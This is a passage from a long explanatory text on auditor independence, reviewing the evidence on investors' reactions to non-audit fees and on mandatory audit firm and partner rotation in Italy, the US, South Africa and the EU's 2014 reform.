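Studies disagree on whether investors reacted badly to these fees. In the early version of Frankel and colleagues' study, shares in the 25 percent of companies with the highest non-audit fees fell by 0.4 percent on the day the companies disclosed the fees. The researchers considered this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Ashbaugh and colleagues found no such reaction.

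Later evidence is stronger. Quick and colleagues list 34 studies of how outsiders respond to non-audit fees, and about half found a clearly negative response. Only five found a clearly positive one, two of them for tax services alone. When companies paid high non-audit fees, their share prices responded less to profit news, their shareholders were more likely to vote against the auditor, and lenders charged some of them more. Schmidt (2012) found that among companies that restated their accounts, those that had paid high non-audit fees were more likely to face a lawsuit.

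The two reviews disagree about one of the largest studies of investors. Habib counts Ghosh and colleagues' results as evidence against high fee ratios. According to Quick and colleagues, investors in that study did not react to the ratio but gave less weight to a client's profits when that client provided a large share of the audit firm's revenue. If that reading is right, those investors were worried about the client's share of revenue, which is what economic theory says should matter.

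A company that needs a lot of advice may also be in trouble, so investors could be marking down its shares for that reason and not because they distrust its audits. Andersen's collapse partly tests this. If investors had thought consulting fees made Andersen's audits unreliable, shares in the clients that paid it the most for consulting should have fallen furthest when its shredding of documents became public, but Chaney and Philipich found that they did not.

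Quick and colleagues treat the gap between investors' fears and the evidence on audit quality largely as a misunderstanding, and suggest that regulators could try to reassure the public instead of banning more services. But investors may not be mistaken. They lose money when an audit fails and can't tell in advance which one will, so it can make sense for them to mark down every company with high non-audit fees even if only a few of those audits are bad.

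## Mandatory rotation of audit firms in Italy and other countries

Limits on consulting leave the audit fee in place, and an auditor may hope to collect it from the same client for decades. *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023), a judgment of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, records the country's audit regulator complaining that some audit firms had kept a client for 80 to 114 years. Some governments therefore limit how many years one firm may audit the same company, a rule known as mandatory firm rotation. Others require only partner rotation, which replaces the individual in charge of the audit while the firm stays.

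### Why a time limit should help

A time limit reduces the future income an auditor risks by upsetting its client. The auditor in the earlier example earns $10,000 a year above its costs once it knows the client's business. Until 2006, Italian law would have given it three-year terms, let the company decide after each term whether to renew, and barred it after nine years.

| Years of the engagement | Next renewal decision | Quasi-rent at stake |
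|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | End of year 3 | $60,000 |
| 4 to 6 | End of year 6 | $30,000 |
| 7 to 9 | None | $0 |

In the last three years, this auditor loses nothing by refusing an improper request, so even a small chance of discovery should make it refuse. Real auditors still have something to lose, because they may hope to sell the company consulting later, and other clients may avoid a firm known for strictness, as Cowle and Rowe found.

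The limit also makes discovery more likely, because a competitor will soon take over the client and look at the old figures. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, quotes a remark from a 2011 PCAOB paper suggesting that Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron if it had known in 1996 that Peat Marwick, now part of KPMG, would replace it in 1997.

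Changing audit firms might reduce even bias that auditors don't notice. A new firm did not approve last year's figures, so it has no earlier judgement to defend, whereas a new partner from the old firm would have to criticise a colleague. But the company also chooses and pays the new firm. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people favoured whoever they worked for after a very short acquaintance, so a nine-year limit would not prevent this bias.

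### How it could backfire

Opponents argue that each change of auditor loses knowledge of the client, so a new auditor may miss material errors while it learns the business. Florio (2024) sets out this argument in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*. Rotation could improve reporting but worsen detection. The auditor in the earlier example had an audit quality of 72 percent, and a new auditor that finds only 70 percent of problems does worse even if it reports every one.

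A time limit could also give auditors less reason to learn about a client, since much of that knowledge is useless for other clients. An auditor with two years left may not bother to study a new division. Theorists disagree about how audit quality would change over the engagement. According to Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, a 1996 model by Elitzur and Falk predicts that planned audit quality falls over time and is lowest in the last period. An unpublished 2010 model by Lu and Sivaramakrishnan predicts that auditors are lenient in the early years and stricter later. Gietzmann and Sen (2002) concluded that rotation is worthwhile only in small markets, where a few clients matter a great deal to each auditor.

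Rotation also costs money. The company has to run a tender and explain its business to new auditors, and the new firm has to recover its start-up costs. Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott (2012), in *What Do We Know About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, mention estimates of a 20 percent rise in audit costs but say the true figure is hard to determine. They also point out that investors would lose a warning sign. When a company drops its auditor voluntarily, investors can ask whether it is shopping for a better opinion. If the law forces the change, the company can pick a more lenient firm without attracting attention.

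### Fees, hours and errors in Italy

Italy required companies to rotate audit firms by a presidential decree in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. Companies could replace their auditor after three or six years, but the large majority kept the same firm for the full nine years.

Italy is a good place to study rotation because it strictly limited what else auditors could sell to listed clients. Auditing brought in about 90 percent of the large audit firms' revenue, so consulting is unlikely to distort the results much. Auditors also faced a low risk of lawsuits. Italy scores 6.22 on a widely used index of that risk, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15. Italian findings may therefore apply better to the rest of Europe than to the United States.

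Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, used data on fees and working hours to study changes of audit firm. Outgoing auditors did not cut their effort in their final year, contrary to Elitzur and Falk's prediction. However, they charged 7 percent more than normal, possibly because they no longer had to worry about annoying the client.

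Incoming auditors charged 16 percent less than normal in their first year, although they worked 17 percent more hours. They therefore earned about 28 percent less per hour than normal (0.84 ÷ 1.17 = 0.72). In later years they charged more than normal, and these extra fees exceeded the initial discount. This pattern fits DeAngelo's theory of low-balling, and Italy's limits on other services make it less likely that firms bid low to win consulting work.

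The extra hours did not prevent a drop in audit quality. Companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Cameran and Francis's team concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation. According to Florio, the data came from the large audit firms, which have an interest in the result.

Disciplinary records also suggest that audits are weakest in an auditor's early years with a client. Between 1992 and 2004 the Italian markets regulator, Consob, suspended audit partners on suspicion of not applying auditing standards properly. Of these suspensions, 58 percent concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Only 39 percent of audits fell in those years in the sample that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied, which covers a similar period.

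### What auditors do when they cannot be reappointed

In a 2016 journal article, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared the three terms. They expected auditors to be strictest in the last term, when renewal was no longer possible. Their sample covered 1,184 company-years from 171 Italian non-financial companies between 1985 and 2004, all audited by large firms.

There were too few companies in each industry to estimate the Jones model, so they used a simpler measure based on working capital. This is mainly stock and money owed by customers, minus bills the company has yet to pay. The measure assumes that working capital normally grows in line with sales:

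abnormal accruals = WC₁ − (WC₀ ÷ S₀) × S₁

WC is working capital excluding cash and short-term debt, S is sales, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for last year and this year. Suppose a company's sales rise from 100 to 110 and its working capital from 20 to 24. If working capital had grown at the same rate as sales, it would have risen to 22, so abnormal accruals are 2, or 1.8 percent of this year's sales. A positive figure may mean the company has overvalued its inventory or included bills that customers will never pay.

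Abnormal accruals were lower in the third term than in the first, by an average of 1.2 percent of sales. For a company with sales of $500 million, that is about $6 million less in reported profit. Companies also recorded losses sooner in the third term, and their share prices moved more closely with their profits, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

This comparison is the most direct test of whether auditors soften ordinary audits to be reappointed. Studies of important clients compare different companies, which may differ in many other ways. The Italian study compared each company with itself over time, and the company chose and paid its auditor in all three terms. The law fixed in advance the date from which the auditor could no longer hope for renewal, so neither side could choose it to suit the accounts. If auditors never softened their work to keep a client, their work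 should not have changed after that date.

Experience is the main rival explanation, since an auditor in its eighth year knows more than one in its second. Two results count against it. Most learning should happen early, but a simple comparison of averages showed no significant difference between the first and second terms, and the drop came in the third. Better knowledge should also make accounts more accurate in both directions, lowering overstated profits and raising understated ones. Instead, accruals fell even at companies where they were already lowering profit, which looks more like caution than expertise.

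The evidence on timing is not strong, however. The difference between the second and third terms was only marginally significant, and only for accruals that raised profit. A model in which companies became steadily more cautious with each year of the engagement also fitted the data. The sample left out companies that had never gone through a compulsory change, so it may over-represent auditors who kept their clients happy in the first six years. Cautious auditors can also be inaccurate.

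### Reconciling the two results

Both Italian studies found weaker audits in an auditor's early years with a client, but they disagree about the reason. If new auditors do poor work because they don't know the client, mandatory rotation does harm by giving every company a new auditor at least once every nine years. If they are lenient because they want their contract renewed, rotation helps, since it creates a period when renewal is impossible.

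Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, the rule has a drawback as well as a benefit. Under a nine-year limit, at least a third of audits take place in an auditor's first three years with a company. In the United States, where about 5 percent of companies change auditors each year, the share is roughly 14 percent. For the rule to improve audits overall, stricter work in years seven to nine would have to outweigh the harm from the additional early years. Neither study can show whether it does, because neither compared Italian companies with similar ones that had no time limit.

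Corbella and colleagues (2015) also studied Italian companies. According to Florio, one of the researchers, they found that rotation improved audits. Another study, which looked at rotating partners as well as firms, found no such benefit.

### Changing the partner as well as the firm

Under rules Italy introduced in 2006, companies appointed an audit firm for a non-renewable nine-year term, and the partner in charge had to be replaced after six years (seven from 2013). *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) used about 1,100 company-years from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two changes.

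The arrival of a new partner improved all three of their measures. The average size of abnormal working-capital accruals fell by 36 percent, and the measures of accruals and revenue that their models could not explain fell by 26 percent. Companies were also somewhat less likely to report a very small profit, which Aobdia had linked to deficient audits. Share prices responded more strongly to profits in these years.

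A change of firm added no further improvement. The combined effect of the new firm and the new partner who always comes with it was close to zero, and share prices responded less to profits than after a change of partner alone. The sample included fewer than 100 compulsory changes of firm, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Horton and colleagues offer two explanations. Losing the old firm's knowledge of the client may cancel out the benefit of a new partner, in which case rotating partners within the same firm would be enough. Alternatively, partner rotation may work only because a rival firm will take over within a few years. A new partner who finds a colleague's mistake might prefer to keep quiet if the firm expected to keep the client indefinitely, but not if a competitor were likely to expose the mistake. Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation,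 so Italian data cannot show which explanation is right.

These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. Horton and colleagues mainly compared the year of a change with other years, and in one test they compared it only with the year before. If auditors do their strictest work just before they leave, that test compares the old firm's best year with the new firm's worst and misses the rule's main benefit. The data for 1993 to 2005, when auditors still had to seek renewal, show some sign of better audits in the year before a compulsory change. After 2006 auditors had no renewals to win, so their last years should have differed less from the others.

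In the older period, Horton and colleagues also found less inflated profits in a new audit firm's first year, while Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found the most aggressive accounting in the firm's first three years. New auditors worked unusually long hours in their first year, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

### Laboratory markets, Spain and South Korea

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) tested mandatory rotation in a laboratory experiment. Participants played managers and auditors under four sets of rules, in which auditors had a maximum term (mandatory rotation), a guaranteed minimum term, both or neither. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour when there was a maximum term. In most other experiments, auditors also behaved more independently under rotation, according to Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues. A laboratory game leaves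 out most of what a real auditor has to learn about a client, so it shows the benefits of rotation better than the drawbacks.

Spain adopted mandatory firm rotation but dropped the rule before any company had to change its auditor. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009), as described by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, compared audits from 1991 to 1994, when the limit was in force, with those from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about rotation itself, because no auditor reached its last term under the rule or was replaced because of it. At most, it suggests that auditors do not change their behavior while a time limit is still distant.

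South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found no significant change in discretionary accruals at companies that had to switch, but auditors' fees and working hours rose, even at companies that did not have to. Florio cites two later studies, by Choi and colleagues (2017) and Mali and Lim (2018), that found worse audits under the rule and better ones after Korea abolished it. The global financial crisis happened while the rule was in force, so any comparison with the years before and after the rule is unreliable.

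Canada, Greece, Latvia and the Czech Republic have also abandoned firm rotation. These reversals don't show that rotation made audits worse, because Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues found that the reasons for them were poorly documented. Costs or lobbying could explain them just as well as bad audits could.

### Partner rotation in American inspection data

The United States has required partner rotation since 1978, at first after seven years and, since Sarbanes-Oxley, after five. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The records covered 3,852 changes of partner, about 2,400 of which happened because the partner had reached the five-year limit.

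Audits did not get worse as partners approached the limit, and new partners brought little visible benefit. This held for accruals, going-concern opinions, opinions on internal controls and inspection findings. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals of less than 0.1 percent of assets per year, so a small sample can't explain the result. Companies did announce more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived, which may mean that new partners found old mistakes.

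Audit firms appear to work hard to make these partner changes go smoothly. New partners put in extra hours in their first year, while fees fell. At large clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year instead, probably because the successor was already following the work. This "shadowing" preserves knowledge of the client, but it also teaches the new partner to view the company as the old partner did.

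Partner rotation brought no benefit in the United States, which fits Horton and colleagues' second explanation, that it helps only when a rival firm is due to follow. Another, simpler explanation is that American auditors face frequent lawsuits and inspections, and five years may be too short for an audit to deteriorate. In that case, the study cannot show what would happen if partners stayed for twenty years.

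Gipper and colleagues also examined 431 cases in which a company changed audit firms. In the first year, new firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with their audits. New firms may therefore be more willing to criticise, as supporters of rotation would predict, and more likely to make mistakes, as opponents would predict. But most of these companies chose to switch, and some may have done so because they were in trouble.

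### The balance of 128 studies

Florio reviewed 128 studies of firm and partner rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 reached favourable conclusions, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. The 92 that examined audit quality split similarly: 32 favourable, 29 unfavourable, 22 neutral and 9 mixed.

The evenly split studies did not all use the same method. Of the 80 that looked only at firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Many of these, especially in the United States, compared new auditors with long-serving ones and treated the difference as the likely effect of a time limit. For example, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found fraud more often where the auditor had served for three years or less, and Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that newer auditors more often failed to warn before a bankruptcy.

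These findings support the view that new auditors miss things, but companies in trouble are also more likely to change auditors. Forced rotation would send new auditors to healthy companies as well. Auditors with no time limit never face a last term, so these studies cannot detect the benefit that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta looked for. Research on companies that had to leave Arthur Andersen has a different problem, because their new auditors were watching for another Enron.

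According to Florio, studies from countries that applied the rule were more favourable, with no negative results on audit quality from company data in Brazil, Italy, Nigeria or Turkey. This summary is too generous. Florio describes the 2015 study by Cameran and colleagues as showing better audits among clients of smaller audit firms, but according to its abstract, earnings were of lower quality after rotation. The studies of actual rotation in South Korea and Indonesia were also negative. Counting studies gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, so the near tie is better evidence that researchers disagree than that the rule has no effect.

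Rotation has a somewhat better record on independence in appearance. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues found that in most surveys and experiments, investors, judges and directors considered auditors more independent under rotation. Later experiments in Austria and Germany, which Florio reviews, found that rotating firms did not make auditors look more independent than rotating partners did.

In *Auditor rotation*, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) conclude from the most recent studies of mandatory rotation that rotating firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that rotating partners may be the more balanced choice. Both worked on some of the Italian research. Their conclusion about firm rotation is reasonable given what researchers have measured so far. The case for partner rotation is weaker, because it relies heavily on evidence from a country that also required firms to rotate.

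### Why the United States declined

After Enron, Congress considered mandatory firm rotation but settled for a shorter limit on how long a partner could audit the same company. In 2003 its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to strengthen independence, given the cost of changing auditors and the loss of the previous auditor's knowledge of the company. It recommended waiting to see how the other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms worked.

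The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011 with a concept release, a paper that asks for comments before any formal proposal. The release drew 684 letters, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to prohibit the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB gave up the idea in early 2014 under political pressure, according to Horton and colleagues.

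Some of the opposition to mandatory rotation had a sound basis. Zanella reports in *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* that Cameran, Francis and their co-researchers warned rotation might do more harm in the United States than in Italy, because American audit firms would have to reorganise to serve much larger clients. But the United States never tried the rule, even on a small group of companies, so American regulators rejected it without direct evidence about their own market.

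### South Africa's rule and a new proposal in Australia

In June 2017, South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors published a rule that limited audit firms to ten consecutive years with a listed company or other public-interest client, followed by at least five years away. The rule was to take effect in April 2023. The board argued that finance directors often came from the same few audit firms they later hired, and that the heads of audit committees knew the auditors too well. It had also considered compulsory tendering and joint audits, in which two firms share the work.

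An association of accountants, some of whom ran small and medium-sized audit practices, challenged the rule in court. On 31 May 2023, two months after the rule was due to start, the Supreme Court of Appeal struck it down. The law allowed the board to set standards of competence, ethics and conduct, and the court held that a limit on whom companies could appoint was not such a standard. The judges did not decide whether rotation improves audits. Kgwete (2026), in *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers*, criticises the judgment as a missed chance to support the regulator.

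By then 91 percent of listed companies had changed audit firms, according to CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!*. Harber and colleagues (2022), whose work Florio describes, interviewed heads of audit committees that had switched early. The committee heads said the new auditors' fresh perspective was more useful than they had expected, and the loss of the old firm's knowledge less harmful. Before the change, finance directors and auditors had mostly predicted higher costs. The interviews deserve some weight because the committee heads had experienced audits before and after a switch, but audit committees help choose the new firm and have reason to be pleased with their choice.

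Australia, which has relied on partner rotation since 2006, is now considering rotation of firms. Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, reports that a Treasury options paper includes firm rotation alongside a cap on the size of partnerships and the separation of auditing from consulting. The review followed inquiries into a 2023 scandal in which PwC used confidential government tax plans to win clients, which firm rotation would not have prevented.

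## The European Union's 2014 rules on rotation and non-audit services

In April 2014 the European Union limited how long an audit firm can keep a client and what else it can sell that client. The main law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which the European Commission published the consultation paper "Audit Policy: Lessons from the Crisis". The rules have applied since 17 June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. According to the Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, lobbying had considerably weakened the rules by then.

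### What the rules require

Under the central rule of the EU's 2014 regulation, an audit firm can't serve the same company for more than ten years (Better Regulation, *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*). Each member state can adjust this limit and several others.

| Subject | European rule | What a member state can change |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | Leaves after 10 years and stays away for 4 | Set a shorter limit, or allow 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it then hires two firms for a joint audit |
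| Partner in charge | Leaves after 7 years and stays away for 3 | Set a shorter limit |
| Banned services | Most tax work, bookkeeping, payroll, valuations, internal audit, design of financial systems, some legal and personnel work | Ban more services, or allow some tax and valuation work that has little or no effect on the accounts |
| Other non-audit services | Fees of at most 70 percent of average audit fees | Set a lower cap, or let a regulator exempt an audit firm for up to two years |
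| Dependence on one client | Special review above 15 percent of the audit firm's fees | Set a stricter test |

The 70 percent cap applies to services the regulation allows, except work that the law requires an auditor to do. Suppose a company paid audit fees of €1.8 million, €2 million and €2.2 million over the last three years. The average is €2 million, so the auditor can charge at most €1.4 million for these services this year. Over half of the American companies in the early version of Frankel and colleagues' study paid their auditors more for other services than for the audit, so a cap like this would have affected many of them.

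If one client provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which then considers whether a second audit firm should review the work before the report comes out. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue for up to two more years.

Arthur Andersen's consulting fees from Enron in 2000 were 108 percent of its audit fees, well above the EU's cap, and the regulation would have banned Andersen from doing Enron's internal audits. But the dependence test would not have applied, because it compares a client's fees with the income of the whole firm rather than the local office, and Enron provided only about half of 1 percent of Andersen's income. The test can help with small audit firms, but the largest firms are too big for any one client to come near 15 percent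 of their income.

The regulation also changed how companies choose an auditor. The audit committee must organise a tender, recommend at least two candidates and say which one it prefers. The board has to tell shareholders if it disagrees. Smaller companies don't have to hold the tender. These steps give non-executive directors more influence over the choice, but the company still selects its auditor and pays the fee.

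### The long transition

The regulation gave companies with long-serving auditors several more years before they had to change firms. A company whose auditor had served for at least 20 years by June 2014 could keep renewing the appointment until 17 June 2020, and one whose auditor had served for 11 to 19 years could do so until 17 June 2023. Auditors who had served for less time faced the ordinary ten-year limit. Federsel calculates in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* that the last companies without an extension had to change auditors for financial years ending in June 2024.

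The cap also took effect with a delay, because it applies only after an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three consecutive years. If the count began with the first financial year under the new rules, the cap first applied in 2020 for a company that reports by calendar year. Studies that end before 2020 therefore provide little evidence of how either limit works when it binds. At most they can show how companies and auditors prepared for the limits.

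### What happened to the audit market

*EU Statutory Audit Reform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, compared the market before and after the rules took effect, using company data for 2013 to 2017 and surveys of auditors and their clients. The non-audit fees that companies paid their own auditors fell, especially where they had been high relative to the audit fee. Most companies could not have reached the cap until years later, so the list of banned services, which applied at once, probably explains much of the fall. Some companies may also have cut back early.

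Average audit fees rose modestly, before adjusting for inflation. Willekens and colleagues attribute the rise to longer audits and the added complexity of auditing multinational groups, whose subsidiaries may face different rules in each country. The reform itself created some of that complexity, because member states used the options it gave them in very different ways.

The reform also aimed to make the market less dependent on the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and is higher when a few firms hold most of the market. The index hardly changed across the EU as a whole, but it fell in almost half the member states and in the market for auditing banks and insurers. Firms outside the Big Four gained some business. Rivalry also grew, in that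 clients switched audit firms more often and market shares became less stable.

Differences between countries help show which of these changes came from rotation. Concentration and the Big Four's share fell in countries that applied the time limit strictly, especially among financial companies, but changed little in countries that allowed longer extensions. Companies switched auditors more often in both groups, so some of the extra switching may have had other causes. The option to extend an appointment through a joint audit had a clearer effect. The share of financial companies with joint audits almost doubled in countries that offered it but did not rise in the others.

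Most companies that switched auditors chose the same type of firm, typically moving from one of the Big Four to another. De Groen, Andersson and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern over a longer period in *Study on the Audit Directive*, a review commissioned by the European Commission and published by ECMI, a capital markets research institute. They conclude that the reform made auditors more independent but did not increase competition as intended. Companies often invited smaller audit firms to bid, but the larger and more complicated the company, the less likely these firms were to take part or win.

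This limits what rotation can do for a very large bank. One of the Big Four is its current auditor and has to leave. Another may be advising the bank on its financial systems and would have to give up that work to become its auditor. That may leave only two realistic candidates, so the bank's audit committee has little choice if it wants the strictest auditor.

The problem of market concentration persisted while the number of auditors and audit firms fell significantly, according to *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025). Despite the limits on non-audit services, these audit firms earn an average of 67 percent of their revenue from such services. The EU commissioner for financial services, who gave this figure in *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* (Albuquerque, 2025), said that it could raise concerns about independence and quality. The cap on non-audit fees doesn't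 limit what a firm earns from advising companies it doesn't audit.

### Earnings management at listed companies

Willekens and colleagues could not tell whether these market changes had improved audits or would do so later. Mnif and Bouassida (2026) addressed that question in the *Managerial Auditing Journal*, using discretionary accruals at European listed companies. After adjusting for the companies' size, debt and profitability, they found lower discretionary accruals after the reform than before, according to *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver*, a summary by the EU-funded academic project EUTRUST.

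Mnif and Bouassida also tried to separate the effects of the individual rules. They linked the cap on fees to less earnings management, but the outright ban on certain services to more of it. Accruals were lower at companies that had financial experts on their audit committees and at those whose auditors had served longer.

EUTRUST suggests that the ban did harm because auditors lost knowledge they had gained from advising the client, while the cap let them keep some of it. This is possible, but companies that had bought many of the banned services may have had more complicated accounts. The cap could not yet have restricted most companies before 2020, so its direct effect is also hard to credit for the cap's result in those years. Lennox's American study found no improvement after limits on tax services.

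The link between long auditor service and low accruals does not settle whether a time limit helps, although EUTRUST treats it as contradicting the main argument for rotation. Under a time limit, a long-serving auditor will soon have to leave and may become stricter as the limit approaches. In Italy, accounts were most cautious in the auditor's last term. The link could also arise because auditors learn more about their clients over time, or because well-run companies keep their auditors longer.

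### Loan losses at European banks

Banks' accounts require a different measure of earnings management, because their most important estimate is how many borrowers won't repay. A bank sets aside money for these losses, called a provision, which reduces its profit. Christofidou, Katsikas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the 2016 EU Audit Reforms, Oversight, and Corruption*, studied 134 banks in 26 EU countries from 2012 to 2023. These banks held roughly 85 to 90 percent of the sector's assets. The first step was to predict each bank's normal provisions:

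LLP = β₀ + β₁ NPL + β₂ ALL + β₃ GGDP + ε

LLP is the bank's loan loss provisions, NPL is loans on which borrowers have fallen behind, ALL is the reserve the bank already holds against losses, and GGDP is the country's economic growth. LLP, NPL and ALL are shares of total loans. The remainder, ε, plays the same role as discretionary accruals in the Jones model. If the equation predicts provisions of 1 percent of loans and a bank with €10 billion in loans sets aside only 0.7 percent, its profit before tax is €30 million higher than it would be with the predicted provisions.

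The second step tested whether a bank's remainder in one year predicted its remainder in the next, allowing for its size, profitability and capital. Before the reform it did, which suggests that banks that managed their earnings tended to keep doing so. Christofidou and colleagues found a marked decline in earnings management after 2016. They also found that low corruption and good enforcement of money-laundering rules did not reduce manipulation on their own, but became more effective after the reform.

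The study has no comparison group of banks outside the EU, so at least two other large events could have caused the changes it attributes to the audit reform. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's most important banks, and it examines their provisions closely. In January 2018 a new accounting standard, IFRS 9, changed how banks calculate provisions by requiring them to record expected losses earlier. Either event could have altered the relationship between bad loans and provisions, on which the study's measure of earnings management depends. The decline in earnings management may be real, but this study gives little reason to attribute it to rotation or limits on consulting.

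### Whether new auditors look at different things

The reform also gave researchers a view of the audit itself. Auditors used to publish little more than a pass or a fail. Since 2016 they have had to describe the most serious risks of error they considered, known as key audit matters. The auditor takes the matters it discussed with the company's directors, picks out those that needed significant attention, and publishes the ones it thinks most important. A typical key audit matter might be the value of a business the company bought, or the year in which it recorded income from long contracts.

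Federsel used these lists to test whether a new auditor examines a company differently. The sample covered 6,103 company-years from 2018 to 2022 at non-financial companies in 26 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Iceland and Norway. For each company, Federsel counted the matters that the auditor had added, kept or dropped since the year before.

The list changed considerably when the audit firm changed, but barely changed when only the partner did. The result was similar whether the change was compulsory or voluntary, which makes it less likely that companies in trouble explain the pattern. New topics appeared mainly in the year of the change, and auditors added fewer the longer they stayed. Federsel cites Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun (2023), who found the same difference between changing firms and changing partners in South Africa.

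Federsel argues that audit firms standardise their audits, so a new partner inherits the old approach. European law may strengthen this effect by requiring firms to replace senior staff gradually. Gipper and colleagues found that American firms do something similar without such a rule, by having new partners shadow the old ones.

This seems to conflict with Horton and colleagues' finding that a new partner improved Italian companies' accounts and a new firm brought no further improvement. But the two studies measure different things. A new firm may examine new areas and still make more mistakes there because it doesn't know the business. A new partner could examine the same areas as before but be less willing to accept the managers' figures.

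Some of the change in topics may also come from differences in how firms report. One firm might list "revenue recognition" for almost every client, and another might mention it only when something looks unusual. The list would then change when a company switched firms, even if both firms did the same tests. Federsel's result is good evidence that a new firm brings a new perspective, but it doesn't show that the new firm finds more errors.

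The corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts are a better and more direct measure than accruals, and disclosure practices in Croatia make them visible. *Audit Quality in the Context of Audit Reform Across the European Union* (Šušak, 2026) applies this measure to companies on the Zagreb Stock Exchange from 2016 to 2019. That period is poor for judging the reform because, for a company that reports by calendar year, it includes only one year before the new rules and ends before the 2020 deadline for the longest-serving auditors.

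### Why it is hard to credit any one rule

Suppose that researchers find discretionary accruals fell by 0.8 percent of assets after 2016. That change combines several effects:

total change = R + S + C + T

A comparison of European companies before and after 2016 measures only the combined effect of rotation, the limits on non-audit services, the reform's other parts (such as stronger audit committees and longer audit reports), and everything else that happened at the same time. Adding companies from outside the EU as a comparison group can remove much of the effect of unrelated events, but the parts of the reform all took effect on the same day, so the comparison still can't separate them.

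Comparing countries that chose different national options can partly isolate the effect of rotation. Suppose accruals fell by 0.8 percent of assets in countries that applied a strict time limit and by 0.5 percent in countries that allowed long extensions. If S, C and T were the same in both groups, the difference of 0.3 percentage points would be the extra effect of strict rotation. It would not be the full effect of rotation, because the second group has a time limit too.

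The assumption that everything else was the same is doubtful. Governments chose their own rules, and one worried about auditors might have shortened the time limit, banned more services and given its regulator more money at the same time. The measured effect of rotation would then include the effects of the other two changes. A government could also have chosen long extensions because its largest companies asked for them, and those companies may differ from others in how they manage their earnings.

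The transition rules allow a better test of rotation. A company whose auditor had served for 20 years in June 2014 lost the right to renew in 2020, while one whose auditor had served for 19 years could wait until 2023. These two groups should be similar on average, and the limits on non-audit services applied equally to both. If the accounts of the first group improved or worsened relative to the second between 2020 and 2023, rotation would be the most likely reason. The test would need many companies close to the 20-year line, and it would be weaker if many of them changed auditors early. It would also measure the effect of ending very long relationships better than the effect of a ten-year limit in general.

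Accounts seem to have improved somewhat after 2016, and companies bought less consulting from their auditors. The reform may have caused part of the improvement, but until someone separates the effects of rotation from those of the limits on services, nobody can say with confidence how much either contributed.

### The Commission's view and its plans for supervision

The Commission has been more positive. Albuquerque said in September 2025 that the 2014 reform had brought "real improvements", and that there was no "compelling case for far-reaching changes". This view rests partly on feedback from people in the market, who reported better audits, more independence and more competition. De Groen and colleagues likewise found that audit committee members, and to a lesser extent auditors, thought rotation had improved quality. As in South Africa, though, committee members were judging auditors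 they had helped to choose, and auditors were judging their own profession. The reported gain in competition is also hard to reconcile with De Groen and colleagues' conclusion about the market.

The Commission focused instead on the national regulators that inspect audits. Albuquerque said that some of them can search premises and seize documents while others can't, and that a shortage of experienced staff has reduced inspections even in banking and insurance. The European committee that coordinates the regulators has no legal authority and no budget of its own. Stronger supervision would make an auditor's concession to a client more likely to be discovered, but the auditor would still gain as much by keeping the client.

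Accountancy Europe, the profession's European association, said in *Audit update* (2025) that a proposal for a law on audit supervision could come in the second half of 2026. *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee*, from Forvis Mazars, says the Commission held a consultation in April 2026. The 2014 regulation separately requires the Commission to report by 17 June 2028 on how the rules have worked. By then, researchers should have several years of accounts from companies that had to replace their longest-serving auditors.

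## What happens when someone else chooses or pays the auditor

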